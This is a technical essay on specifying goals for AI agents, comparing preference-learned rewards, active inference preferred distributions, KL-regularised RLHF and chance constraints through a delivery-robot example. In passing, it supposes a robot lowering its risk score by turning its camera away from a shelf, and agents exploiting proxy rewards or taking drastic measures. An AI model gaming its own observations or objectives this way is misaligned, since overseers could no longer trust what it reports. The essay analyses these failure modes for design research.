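The loop also needs a correct model of how judges decide. The formula above assumes they compare the total reward within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, a car avoids a likely crash but gets scraped. The first clip contains more reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

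Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones:

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

V*(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent acts optimally. Q*(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a and then acts optimally. An optimal action adds no regret, even if it turns out badly. The chance of preferring a clip follows the same logistic curve as before, but uses the difference in regret instead of reward.

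The regret and total-reward models were tested on 1,812 comparisons that fifty people made in a grid game, where a van earns 50 dollars at its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Regret predicted their choices better, with an average prediction loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for a coin toss. It also led to a nearly optimal policy more often when there were few comparisons, though both models did well with enough data. The participants had learned the dollar values beforehand, so the study shows how people express an objective they already know, but not whether they could work out a fair price for an accident.

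The wrong model of how people choose between clips can lead to the wrong reward even with unlimited data. When all clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes none of the predicted choices. Adding 2 points per step would turn the delivery robot's penalty of 1 per step into a gain of 1, and the robot would then get the most reward by never arriving.

Risk causes a different problem, because comparisons of outcomes may not show whether a gamble is worth taking. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that wins or loses 10 with equal chances. If the win is worth 9 instead, the gamble is a bad bet, and if it is worth 11, a good one. In both cases, judges who always choose the clip with more reward prefer winning to safety and safety to losing. The delivery robot's judges would likewise rank a clean short run first,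 a long run second and a broken shelf last whether the penalty c is 20 or 60, even though the best route changes at 40.

Inconsistent judges would reveal more, because how often they choose "wrong" depends on the size of the difference. Judges who used regret would also settle the question, since they would prefer the better route even on a day when the worse one did no harm. But they would already have to know which route was better, and the designer hoped to learn that from them. Both difficulties grow when accidents are rare.

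Most algorithms still assume that people judge by total reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people instead judge by regret and the algorithm treats what it learns as a reward. Contrastive preference learning avoids this mismatch by training the policy directly on a regret model. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) explain in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* that the method resembles direct preference optimisation but sums the log ratios over all the actions in a clip, which suits robots that make many decisions in a row.

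### The behaviour people compare

Comparisons give information only about behaviour that someone has seen or imagined. If no clip shows the delivery robot near the glass shelf, the reward model's prediction for that situation is a guess. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that useful comparisons require varied runs, including bad ones, which can be unsafe to collect in the real world. A simulator can supply bad runs if it reproduces the hazard.

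Gong and colleagues argue that preferences alone are not enough for safety, even when recordings of the danger exist. They have people choose the better of two clips and also label each clip safe or unsafe. They then train the policy to satisfy the safety labels as a constraint, but this still requires recordings that include the danger.

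## The case for stating goals as a preferred distribution of outcomes

Comparisons don't specify how often the shop's owner would tolerate a broken shelf. A preference distribution does, and active inference is a method for acting on it. Active inference grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that perception, learning and action are all ways of reducing the mismatch between the brain's internal model and the world.

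### Beliefs and plans

An active inference agent has a generative model, a probabilistic description of how the environment produces the agent's observations. One part of the model predicts how the state changes when the agent acts, and another predicts what the sensors will show in each state. For the delivery robot, the first part includes the 10% chance of a breakage on the short route, and the second includes how reliably the camera detects broken glass.

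Perception uses the model to work backwards from observations to states. Suppose the camera reports a breakage 90% of the time when the shelf is broken and 5% of the time when it is intact. If the robot takes the short route and the camera reports a breakage, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the shelf really is broken:

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 67%

In large models this calculation takes too long, so the agent looks for an approximate belief q(x) about the state x. It does this by minimising the variational free energy:

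F = KL[q(x) ‖ p(x)] − E[log p(y | x)]

Here p(x) is the agent's belief before it observed y, and E is an average under the new belief q. The first term measures how far the belief has moved, and the second measures how well the new belief explains the observation.

To plan, the agent considers several plans, each a sequence of actions. It uses the model to predict the states and observations that would follow from each plan, then gives each plan a score.

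### Expected free energy

The score is the expected free energy, G, and lower is better. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, builds it from two terms and adds a third when the agent is still learning its model:

G(plan) = risk + ambiguity − novelty

- Risk is KL[q(x | plan) ‖ p̂(x)], the KL divergence from the states the agent predicts to the preferred distribution p̂. It is zero only when the two are the same.
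- Ambiguity is the average uncertainty about what the sensors would show if the agent knew the true state. It counts against plans that lead to places where observations are unreliable.
- Novelty is the amount the agent expects to learn about the unknown numbers in its own model, such as how often a new route leads to breakages.

Suppose the owner would like 60% of deliveries to be quick and 39% slow, with breakages on the remaining 1%.

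| Outcome | Preferred | Predicted, short route | Predicted, long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps, shelf intact | 60% | 90% | 0% |
| 10 steps, shelf intact | 39% | 0% | 100% |
| 6 steps, shelf broken | 1% | 10% | 0% |

To calculate a route's risk, the agent divides each outcome's predicted probability by its preferred probability, takes the logarithm, and averages the results, weighted by the predicted probabilities. The short route's risk is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.01) = 0.60. The long route's is ln(1/0.39) = 0.94, so the short route scores better, with the lower risk.

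Ambiguity can reverse this ranking. If the aisle by the shelf is so dark that the camera is no better than a coin toss at detecting a breakage, the short route's ambiguity is ln 2, or about 0.69. This raises its total score to 1.29, so the robot takes the long route, which now has the lower score. Novelty would lower the score of a route the robot had never tried.

The agent usually gives each plan a probability proportional to exp(−G), where G is the plan's score, so plans with lower scores are more likely but the lowest is not always chosen. De Vries's version adds two terms to this choice, one that favours habitual plans and one that penalises plans whose imagined future departs from what the learned model predicts.

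*Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) defines preferences over observations instead of states. Risk plus ambiguity then equals the average of −log(preferred probability) minus the information the agent expects to gain about the state. Risk and ambiguity together therefore already account for curiosity about the state, and only learning about the model needs a separate term.

### Does this remove reward design?

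Sajid and colleagues argue that good rewards are hard to write. They ask, for example, whether an agent controlling a thermostat should earn a reward for turning on the heating only in winter. They write that active inference "bypasses this problem" because it replaces the reward function with beliefs about preferred outcomes. A reward signal becomes one more observation, which the agent may or may not prefer. They concede that the distinction between rewards and preferences is "in one sense" false, since a reward can be read as the logarithm of a preference.

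De Vries makes the narrower claim that putting preferences inside the generative model avoids "a separate reward-design layer". The formula for G stays the same from task to task, and only the models inside it change. De Vries also objects that a standard reinforcement learning agent has no principled way to resolve uncertainty about whether its reward is correct, because the reward is not part of what it infers. An active inference agent can treat parts of its preference model as unknown and learn them.

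For the delivery robot, the removed layer contained one hand-chosen penalty, c. The preference model contains 60%, 39% and 1%, which somebody also has to choose. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) say explicitly in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* that how to set the preferences is the same question as how to design rewards. The owner may still find percentages easier to give than points, but somebody has to list the hazards, as with penalties and limits.

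*A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) makes the most ambitious safety claim. Wen says the usual numerical preference tables are no more transparent than a neural network's weights, take deep expertise to design, and scale poorly. Wen proposes having a large language model store the agent's beliefs and preferences as sentences, which people could read and correct. Many agents would work in a hierarchy, with higher agents passing preferences to lower ones and human values at the outermost layer.

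Wen compares reinforcement learning to teaching monkeys a card-sorting task, which takes about a year of conditioning, while people learn it from a short verbal instruction. Sentences are easier to inspect than tables, but they can omit difficult tradeoffs. For example, "Avoid breaking the shelf" does not specify how many extra steps the robot should take to avoid it. The language model would have to make that tradeoff when it compares plans, and the tradeoff might be harder to find than a coefficient in a reward function.

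### Matching instead of maximising

The strongest safety argument for active inference is that overshooting a target counts against the agent, just as falling short does. According to Sajid and colleagues, an agent that maximises reward tries to spend all its time in the most rewarding state, while one that matches a distribution spends time in each state in proportion to that state's preferred probability. For example, a CoastRunners agent told to match the scores and finishing times of human players would gain nothing from circling the lagoon for a score that no human reaches, and would do worse if it failed to finish.

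The delivery robot shows the same difference. With a penalty of 20, a maximiser takes the short route every time. Suppose instead that an active inference robot's preferred distribution is 9% quick deliveries, 90% slow ones and 1% breakages. The short route's risk is ln 10 = 2.30 and the long route's is 0.11. If the robot chooses routes with probability proportional to exp(−G), it takes the short route on one delivery in ten and breaks the shelf on 1% of deliveries, as the owner wanted.

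The matching robot's behaviour also changes little when conditions in the shop change. When the chance of a breakage on the short route fell to 5%, a robot with a fixed penalty of 50 began to take that route every time. The matching robot would still use it for about one delivery in ten, and its breakage rate would fall to 0.5% of deliveries.

This works so well because the robot can achieve the preferred distribution. The owner's earlier wish for 60% quick deliveries and 1% breakages is impossible, since only the short route gives quick deliveries and it breaks the shelf one time in ten. The robot compromises by taking the short route on 59% of deliveries, which breaks the shelf on 5.9% of all deliveries, almost six times the stated rate. To write 9%, 90% and 1%, the owner had to know how often the short route causes a breakage. With an explicit limit of 1%, the owner doesn't need to know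 this, because the training algorithm finds the right mixture of routes.

The moderation also depends on choosing plans at random. De Vries notes that an agent may instead take the most probable action. With the 60% preference, a robot that always took the plan with the lowest score would use the short route every time, as the maximiser does. Many versions fall between these two approaches, multiplying G by a precision setting before they compute the probabilities. A precision of 4 would send the robot down the short route on 80% of deliveries and raise breakages to 8%. Sajid and colleagues usually let the agent infer the precision, which avoids manual tuning but means that nobody directly sets how extreme the agent may become.

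Preferences over observations could also let the robot lower its risk without protecting the shelf. Suppose the robot could turn its camera away from the shelf, so that it always recorded an intact one. The predicted observations would then look better than the real outcomes, and with the 60% preference the short route's risk would fall from 0.60 to 0.51. The ambiguity term would not discourage this, because a camera that always shows the same thing is perfectly predictable. Preferences over states avoid this problem as long as the robot's model correctly predicts that the shelf may break unseen.

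Curiosity can be dangerous too. In Machine Learning Street Talk's interview *Dr. Jeff Beck* (2026), Beck, who works on the theory behind active inference, imagines a robot that meets a beach ball for the first time. Stopping would teach it nothing, so it should poke the ball gently, as a child would. But it might learn the most by kicking the ball as hard as possible, and Beck suggests testing such robots in simulation first. The risk term discourages a harmful experiment only if the preferred distribution covers the harm.

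### Learning the preferred distribution

If the numbers are hard to write, the agent could learn them. Sajid and colleagues describe an agent that keeps track of the outcomes it brings about, and these become its preferences. The agent can then settle into a stable pattern of behavior without anyone defining success.

For safety, an agent's own behaviour is the least promising source of preferences, because an agent that learns from it has no independent standard for judging it. A delivery robot that began on the short route would see a broken shelf on 10% of trips and come to expect one that often. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that the niche an agent settles into might look "reward minimising" in reinforcement learning terms.

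Shin and colleagues learn preferences from experts instead. They observe that earlier studies often used the final goal as the preference at every step, which gives poor guidance along the way. For example, a courier doing well on the third step of a delivery is still halfway down an aisle and has not reached the final goal. Their method uses expert demonstrations to learn which observation should follow the current one, which separates short-term preferences from the final goal. The agent then scores its actions by how well the next observation fits these preferences, plus a bonus for gaining information.

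Demonstrations have an advantage over comparisons for accidents that no judge has seen. If skilled couriers never break the shelf, a distribution fitted to their trips will make breakages improbable, and therefore unwanted, even though nobody has labelled them as bad. The probability assigned to a breakage depends on the fitting method. One common rule adds one imaginary case of each of the three outcomes. After 100 trips without a breakage, this rule gives a breakage a preferred probability of about 1%, even if the owner would tolerate only one in a million. It also treats harmless but unfamiliar outcomes as equally unwanted.

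A third proposal uses the behaviour of ordinary people. It appeared in the comments on *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, a post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, and another participant attributes the comment to Jeff Beck. The worry behind it is that an agent told to end world hunger might do so by killing everyone. The commenter suggests a more gradual procedure:

1. Observe how people make decisions in some area, and estimate how often each combination of action and outcome occurs. The results should be acceptable but need not be the best possible.
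2. Train an agent to reproduce that distribution, so that on average it behaves as people do.
3. Make a good outcome slightly more frequent in the target, leave the distribution of actions unchanged, and train a second agent.
4. Look at the results and repeat.

Holding the frequency of each action fixed is meant to rule out drastic measures, but an agent can still improve by choosing better occasions for each action. If human couriers slow down on 30% of trips, the robot can also slow down on 30%, but choose the trips when the aisle is crowded. The commenter admits that some target distributions will be unreachable, which is one reason for taking small steps.

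In the 2026 interview, Beck makes the same proposal for society. The idea is to estimate the current distribution of human actions and outcomes, including how many people go hungry, and have an AI aim for that distribution with a small change. Beck calls writing the objective by hand "the dangerous thing". People would still choose which outcome to change and by how much, but a mistake in a small change should do less damage than a mistake in an objective written from scratch.

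### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes welcomes the aim of building AI that follows human norms and acts in typically human ways, but doubts that anyone can collect the necessary distribution. Most human actions, such as recalling a memory or deciding what to think about, are invisible. Even visible actions are hard to identify in data, since a person may have moved an arm on purpose or something may have knocked it. An AI that does original research would mostly produce outcomes that have never happened, such as new inventions, so records of past behaviour would not show how often they occur.

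These objections are strongest against the systems Byrnes has in mind, which can do science and invent things. A delivery robot has a few visible actions and repeats the same trip every day, so a shop could record human couriers and get a usable distribution. Even then, the last objection applies to accidents too rare to appear in the records.

Byrnes also believes that an AI would need the trial and error of reinforcement learning to understand the world better than people do, and doubts that anyone could build a general AI from active inference alone. An agent limited to typical human actions might be safe partly because it could not do the work people wanted from it. The commenter's small steps are meant to avoid this trade-off, but no experiment in the exchange shows how far they could go.

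Byrnes also warns that an agent that stores its goals as expectations may fall into wishful thinking and start to believe that what it wants is true. The delivery robot might conclude that the shelf is intact because it prefers intact shelves. Byrnes argues that a good design keeps desires and beliefs separate and updates them in different ways, whereas the free energy literature tends to merge them.

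De Vries's design partly addresses this because the predictive model and the preferences are separate factors. The penalty for imagining a future that departs from the learned model also discourages wishful planning, but a sufficiently attractive future could outweigh it. Wen also lists the explicit separation of beliefs and preferences as one of the framework's safety mechanisms.

Byrnes's post mainly attacks the free energy principle, the general theory behind active inference. Byrnes calls the principle a tautology that applies to anything that keeps itself intact, from bacteria to people, and so cannot explain how a particular brain or machine works. A defender in the comments replies that active inference goes further by assuming that an agent has beliefs about the future and chooses actions to minimise expected free energy. A designer can use that method for a robot without accepting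 the principle as a theory of life, so Byrnes's criticism does little to settle whether preferred distributions make good objectives.

### Results so far

The practical evidence is thin. Sajid and colleagues tested hand-set preferences in a nine-square grid world. They also cite Cullen and colleagues (2018), who found that active inference agents did better than reward-maximising agents in the video game Doom. The reward maximisers were the same agents without the information-seeking term, so the result is evidence that seeking information helps, but not that preferences are easier to specify than rewards.

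Shin and colleagues report that their learned preferences performed comparably to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from expert behaviour. This suggests that expert demonstrations are a workable source of preferences, at least in their simulated tasks. But comparable performance gives an engineer who already uses inverse reinforcement learning little reason to switch.

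Expected free energy is also hard to compute exactly, because the calculation considers every possible plan. A robot that can move in four directions has more than a million ten-step plans. Researchers therefore shorten the planning horizon, sample a few plans, or train a neural network to estimate the scores. Each shortcut can miss a harmful consequence that the full calculation would have included.

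Wen proposes experiments on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles, but reports no results. Puzzles would be a limited test of safety because a wrong answer does no harm.

De Vries's paper contains no comparisons with other methods, and its main example, a team of football robots, is a sketch. In it, a player that cannot see the ball would move to get a better view before deciding where to run, without a hand-written bonus for exploring. De Vries considers the theoretical case solid but calls the engineering case "largely unvalidated", because researchers have shown most of the claimed advantages only in small experiments. Those advantages include stopping a calculation early and coping with a failing power supply, which are useful in a robot but don't show that its objective is right.

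The paper's discussion of agent design assumes that the practitioner supplies the generative model, including the preferences. As a future ideal, de Vries describes a cleaning robot whose engineers would state only the results they want, while the robot learned the rest of its model. Even then, the engineers would have to specify which results count as clean and how much damage to the furniture is acceptable.

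## Whether a preferred distribution is a reward function in another form

Engineers who specify how much damage to the furniture is acceptable may be writing a penalty in another form. Early work on active inference suggested otherwise. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) solved a standard control problem, driving an underpowered car up a hill, and reported that they did not need "the notion of reward, value or utility". *What is value* presents prior beliefs as a replacement for cost functions. A few lines of algebra show how much of a preference distribution is a reward and which part is not.

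### Splitting the risk term

Suppose a plan leads to outcome x with probability Q(x), and the designer's preference distribution gives that outcome the probability P*(x). The risk of the plan is the KL divergence between the two, and the logarithm of a ratio splits into a difference:

KL(Q ‖ P*) = Σ Q(x) log[Q(x) ÷ P*(x)] = −E_Q[log P*] − H(Q)

Here E_Q is an average over the plan's predicted outcomes. H(Q) = −Σ Q(x) log Q(x) is their entropy, which is zero when the outcome is certain and grows as the outcomes become more varied. An agent that minimises risk therefore maximises

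E_Q[log P*] + H(Q)

The first term is an ordinary expected reward, where the reward for each outcome is the logarithm of its preferred probability. Conversely, a designer who starts with a reward R can set P*(x) proportional to exp(R(x)) and recover R up to a constant that is the same for every outcome.

The entropy term is a bonus for plans with varied outcomes. No fixed reward for each outcome can reproduce it, because it depends on the probabilities of all the outcomes together. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues) lists this split among four common ways of writing expected free energy. When the sensors are imperfect, the ambiguity term adds a penalty to the reward part.

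### The penalty inside the percentages

Suppose the shop's owner prefers quick deliveries to slow ones by four to one and wants almost no breakages, with a preferred breakage probability of ε.

| Outcome | Short route | Long route | Preferred | Reward (log of preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and clean | 90% | 0% | about 80% | −0.22 |
| Slow and clean | 0% | 100% | about 20% | −1.61 |
| Broken | 10% | 0% | ε | ln ε |

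The long route has an expected reward of −1.61 and no entropy bonus, since its outcome is certain. The short route has an expected reward of −0.20 + 0.1 ln ε and an entropy bonus of 0.33. The long route scores better only if

−1.61 > 0.12 + 0.1 ln ε

which requires ε to be below about 3 in 100 million. If the owner writes "one in a million", a robot that always follows the better plan takes the short route every time and breaks the shelf on one trip in ten.

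Converting the percentages into steps explains the tiny number. The owner's four-to-one preference corresponds to ln 4 = 1.39 for a saving of four steps, so each step is worth about 0.35. Every four steps of penalty therefore divide the preferred probability by four. The old threshold of c = 40 divides 80% by four ten times, which gives about 8 in 10 million. The entropy bonus accounts for the rest. Only the short route receives it, because only that route has an uncertain outcome, so the penalty needed rises from 40 steps to about 49.

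If the owner does not care about speed, however, the two clean outcomes are equally preferred and only the entropy bonus favours the short route. Any ε below about 2% then makes the robot take the long route. A preferred breakage rate of 1% is therefore strict enough for one owner and far too lax for another, depending on the preference they stated about speed. ε works as a penalty on a logarithmic scale, even though it looks like a tolerated accident rate. Making it ten times smaller adds less than seven steps to the penalty in the four-to-one case.

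The preferred probability of breakage must be even smaller for an agent that chooses plans at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(−G). At 3 in 100 million the two routes tie, so this robot takes each half the time and breaks the shelf on 5% of deliveries. To reduce breakages to 1% of deliveries, the owner would have to set the preferred probability to about 1 in 10¹⁷.

### When active inference maximises reward

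The entropy bonus stops an active inference agent from being a pure reward maximiser, but a designer can make it negligible. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) set the preferred probability of each state proportional to exp(kR), where R is the state's reward and k is a positive number that sets how strongly the agent prefers high rewards. Raising k gives every difference in reward more weight, while the bonus cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes.

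Da Costa and colleagues proved that as k goes to infinity, the plans with the lowest expected free energy are all among those with the highest expected reward. If several plans tie on reward, the agent picks the one with the most varied future states, which they describe as keeping its options open.

The delivery robot receives a reward of 14 for a quick delivery, 10 for a slow one and 14 − c for a breakage. With these rewards, the long route has the lower risk when c > 40 + 3.25/k.

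| k | Quick preferred to slow by | Penalty c must exceed | Preferred probability of a breakage at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 to 1 | 72.5 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 0.347 | 4 to 1 | 49.4 | 3 in 100 million |
| 1 | 55 to 1 | 43.3 | 1.6 in 10¹⁹ |
| 10 | 2 × 10¹⁷ to 1 | 40.3 | 1 in 10¹⁷⁵ |

The threshold approaches 40, the value for an ordinary reward maximiser. Near that value, the preferred probabilities are too small for anyone to judge, and the designer would find it easier to write the reward instead.

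The theorem assumes that the agent knows how the environment responds to its actions, and that it can infer the state exactly when it cannot see it directly. The result also depends on how the agent plans. The standard form of active inference scores fixed sequences of actions, then picks the next action by adding up the weights of all the sequences that begin with it. This is guaranteed to maximise reward only when the agent plans one step ahead. Over longer periods, the sum includes sequences with later actions that the agent would never take once it saw what had happened. For example, a robot that looks down the aisle before entering can turn back if it sees a child, but a sequence fixed in advance cannot change in response to what the robot sees.

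A recursive version called sophisticated inference solves this problem. It starts from the last decision and works backwards, assuming the agent will choose well at every later step. Da Costa and colleagues proved that, under the same conditions, sophisticated inference maximises reward over any finite number of steps. They note that the published algorithm usually approximates the inference to save computation, so how well it maximises reward in practice depends on how good the approximation is.

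These conditions concern when the two kinds of agent behave identically. The algebra holds without them, for any plan and any preference distribution.

### The same target in language model training

Developers of language models reached this equivalence from the other side, starting with a reward and arriving at a preferred distribution. Direct preference optimisation relies on the exact solution to the RLHF problem. Written out in full, that solution is

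π*(x) = π_ref(x) × exp(r(x)/β) ÷ Z

where π_ref is the starting model and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r and substituting it into the training objective makes π_ref cancel:

E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z

Z does not depend on the model being trained, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the divergence from π*, just as an active inference agent minimises its divergence from P*. Lowering β, like raising k, shifts π* further towards high reward.

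Suppose the starting model gives three answers with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the target distribution is 21%, 47% and 32%. With β = 0.1, the third answer gets 99.98%.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the formula from little more than the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. The derivation requires the average of exp(r/β) under the starting model to be finite, which always holds if the reward has an upper limit. If the starting model gives every output the same probability, the KL penalty becomes the entropy bonus. Dymetman traces the formula through control theory in the 2000s and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and says that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. The formula is still in regular use. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement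 Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the matching form for training on reasoning tasks, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the optimum as the starting model "exponentially tilted" by the reward.

Some researchers think the distribution is more fundamental than the reward function. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the starting model as a prior belief, exp(r/β) as evidence and π* as the updated belief. They point out that a model trained on reward alone should end up producing only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. One can still write the penalised objective as an expected reward, but that reward has to include β(log π_ref − log π), which changes whenever the model does.

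Korbak and colleagues also cite generative distributional control, a method that minimises the divergence in the opposite direction. It is not equivalent to any reward-maximisation problem, yet it performs about as well as RLHF. They conclude that matching a distribution explains the success of RLHF better than maximising a reward does.

Their argument is a good reason to keep the KL term, but it does not remove the reward, since π* still contains r. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model is only a proxy that a language model can exploit, and that their view so far gives little guidance on choosing training settings. The view is useful in practice because it distinguishes choosing the wrong target from choosing the right one but failing to train the model to match it.

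The equivalence is also less useful for robots than for text. A language model chooses its whole output, so in principle it can match any distribution over texts. The delivery robot chooses only its route, and whether the shelf breaks depends on chance. Suppose a designer applied the formula to the outcomes of the short route, with c = 50 and β = 10. The target distribution would have breakages on 0.07% of trips, but the robot cannot get below 10% on that route however long it trains.

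### Four ways to set the preferences in a small maze

If preferences are rewards in another form, choosing them should raise the same problems as designing rewards. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) tested this in a grid of nine squares. The agents started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right. They did not know in advance where their moves would take them. Only six of the 256 possible four-move plans led to the goal.

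Torresan and colleagues varied the agents' preferences in two ways. A hard goal put nearly all the probability on one square, while a soft goal spread it out according to distance from that square. Some agents had the same preferences at every step, and others had "goal shaping", a separate distribution for each step that marked out a path to the goal. The researchers trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

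| Preferences | Agents that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Hard goals, with shaping | All ten from episode 8 onwards |
| Soft goals, with shaping | Slower to learn, with occasional failures even after episode 17 |
| Soft or hard goal, without shaping | A sharp drop around episode 50, then at least 60% in most episodes |

Without shaping, soft goals did marginally better than hard ones. Agents did best when Torresan and colleagues had written out the route by hand, square by square. This is feasible in a nine-square grid, but they acknowledge that it may be impossible in a more complex environment.

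Intermediate goals also changed what the agents learned. Agents with hard goals and shaping settled on one of the six successful routes and learned less about the rest of the grid. Agents without shaping eventually found all six, so they might cope better if something blocked a path. Potential-based reward shaping does not change how the routes rank, but a designer who writes intermediate preferences has to be sure that the chosen path is a good one.

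#### Why ignorance can look attractive

The agents without shaping also gave some failing plans a better score than successful ones, because of the entropy bonus in the risk term. Suppose the goal square has a preferred probability of 92% and each of the other eight has 1%. If the agent is sure it will be on a wrong square, the risk for that step is ln(1/0.01) = 4.6. If it gives all nine squares equal probability, the risk is only 1.9.

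A familiar route to the goal passes through three squares that are not the goal, so its total risk over four steps is about 13.9. A plan the agent has never tried looks better, with a total of 7.6, because the agent knows nothing about it and so assigns equal probabilities at every step.

Two other parts of the design limited the damage. The agents also scored each plan by how well it fitted their model and observations, which counted against uncertain plans. They chose each move by adding up the probabilities of all the plans that called for it, so one badly scored plan seldom determined the move. Torresan and colleagues also see a benefit in trying unfamiliar plans, because the agent learns where they lead.

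Suppose the delivery robot's preferences are 49% fast and clean, 49% slow and clean, and 2% a broken shelf, and a third route opens. Knowing nothing about the new route, the robot gives each outcome a probability of one third. The risk is 0.68 for the new route and 0.71 for each of the others, so the robot prefers the new route despite expecting to break the shelf one time in three. The separate novelty term would make that route even more attractive.

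Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying preferences "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function". They compare hard goals to sparse rewards, which arrive only at the end of a task, and soft goals to dense rewards, which guide the agent along the way. They add that larger active inference systems often take the reward from a standard reinforcement learning environment, treat it as something the agent observes, and have the agent prefer high values. In those systems, someone has already designed a reward in the usual way.

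### Frequencies as goals

What the distributional form adds comes from the entropy term. A reward maximiser gains nothing by mixing the two routes, but for an agent that matches a distribution, a mixture can be strictly better than either one. If the delivery robot takes the short route on a fraction p of its trips, the divergence of its long-run outcomes from the preferred ones is

p × G_short + (1 − p) × G_long + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

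where G is the risk of each route. The best p makes each route's share proportional to exp(−G), the usual rule for choosing plans. This is why the robot with preferences of 9% quick, 90% slow and 1% broken took the short route on one trip in ten.

A target frequency is useful when the designer wants variety, as with a language model's answers. It is a poor way to describe harm, because falling below the target also counts as an error. Suppose a carpenter secures the glass shelf so that the short route never breaks it. Under the 9%, 90% and 1% preferences, the risk of the short route was 2.30 before the repair and is ln(1/0.09) = 2.41 after it, so the robot uses the short route slightly less even though it is now safe. The repair lowers the risk only if the owner's preferences make a quick, clean delivery at least 26 times as probable as a breakage. An owner who writes 1% almost certainly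 means "at most 1%", which a preference distribution cannot express.

Champion and colleagues show that when sensors are imperfect, only some preferences over observations are compatible with the agent's model of how states produce observations. The delivery robot's camera reports a breakage 5% of the time when the shelf is intact, so it would report breakages at that rate even if the shelf never broke. A preferred rate of 1% for these reports therefore does not match any preference about the shelf itself. The owner would have to know the camera's error rates to set a sensible rate.

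### Zero probability as a ban

A preference distribution can also express an absolute ban, which no finite penalty can do in every environment. If the designer gives an outcome a preferred probability of zero, its reward is log 0, or minus infinity, so any plan with some chance of producing it has infinite risk. With ε = 0, the delivery robot rejects the short route however many steps it would save.

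*Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* builds on this idea by treating punishment as a constraint that marks the states an agent is never found in, and reward as marking the states it tends to revisit. On this view, punishment differs in kind from negative reward, because the agent has to avoid punishment at all times, while a reward is something to reach in the future.

The ban stops working when the agent cannot obey it. If the long route also carries a 1% chance of a breakage, both routes have infinite risk, and the score no longer distinguishes a 1% chance from a 10% chance, even though any owner would want the robot to take the safer route. If the robot can decline a job and the owner has given that outcome some probability, it will decline every job. Few actions in a real shop have exactly no chance of breaking anything, so a robot with an accurate model would nearly always face one of these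 two problems.

A programmer could avoid the infinities by replacing zero with a very small number, but that would restore a finite penalty. With the four-to-one preference for quick deliveries, a value of 10⁻¹⁶ makes a breakage as bad as about 106 extra steps. How much the robot risks to save time would then depend on a number chosen to prevent a numerical error.

Bans are easier to apply to text than to a robot's actions. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. The target distribution gives every text with a curse a probability of zero and scales up the probabilities of the others in proportion, so the model's behaviour is otherwise unchanged. A developer can meet this target by discarding any text with a curse and generating another, but a robot cannot undo an action that has already broken a shelf.

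Training the ban into the model is harder. A neural network normally gives every word at least a tiny probability, which makes the divergence KL(π ‖ π*) infinite from the start. The reverse divergence, KL(π* ‖ π), stays finite but penalizes violations only slightly. A model that cursed in 1% of its texts and otherwise matched the target would have a divergence of just 0.01.

### Limits on probability

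*Chance-Constrained Active Inference* (van de Laar, Şenöz and colleagues, 2021) adds the missing "at most" to active inference as an explicit limit. The designer marks a safe region and sets the largest acceptable probability of leaving it. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit, as in constrained reinforcement learning, but here the algorithm can calculate the multiplier from a formula. If the agent's prediction is already within the limit, the multiplier is zero and the prediction is unchanged. Otherwise the algorithm rescales the prediction. For example, if the agent expects to be safe with 90% probability and the limit on violations is 1%, the algorithm scales the safe part up to 99% and the unsafe part down to 1%. It then looks for actions that bring about the corrected prediction.

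Van de Laar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone that had to stay above a height of 1 in a random vertical wind, with at most a 1% chance of dropping below that height. For comparison, they gave a second drone an ordinary preference distribution, a bell curve centred on a height of 2 with 1% of its area below 1. Both specifications seem to set the same requirement. Each drone flew 10,000 times through a period of downward wind.

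The drone with the limit mostly kept its violations below 1%, while the drone with the preference distribution regularly exceeded 1%. Van de Laar and colleagues explain that a preference is only one influence on the final prediction, so the agent can compromise on it, whereas the limit applies to the prediction itself. The wind's variance was 0.2, slightly more than the preference distribution's variance of about 0.185, so even a drone that aimed exactly at 2 would drop below 1 about 1.3% of the time. Aiming at 2.04 would have reduced this to about 1%. A designer could therefore have corrected the preference by hand, but would have had to do so again whenever the wind's variance changed.

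The drones also behaved differently when they were safe. Above a height of 2, the drone with the preference distribution pushed itself back down, because being too high also deviated from its target. The drone with the limit did nothing until it came close to the unsafe region, which saved effort.

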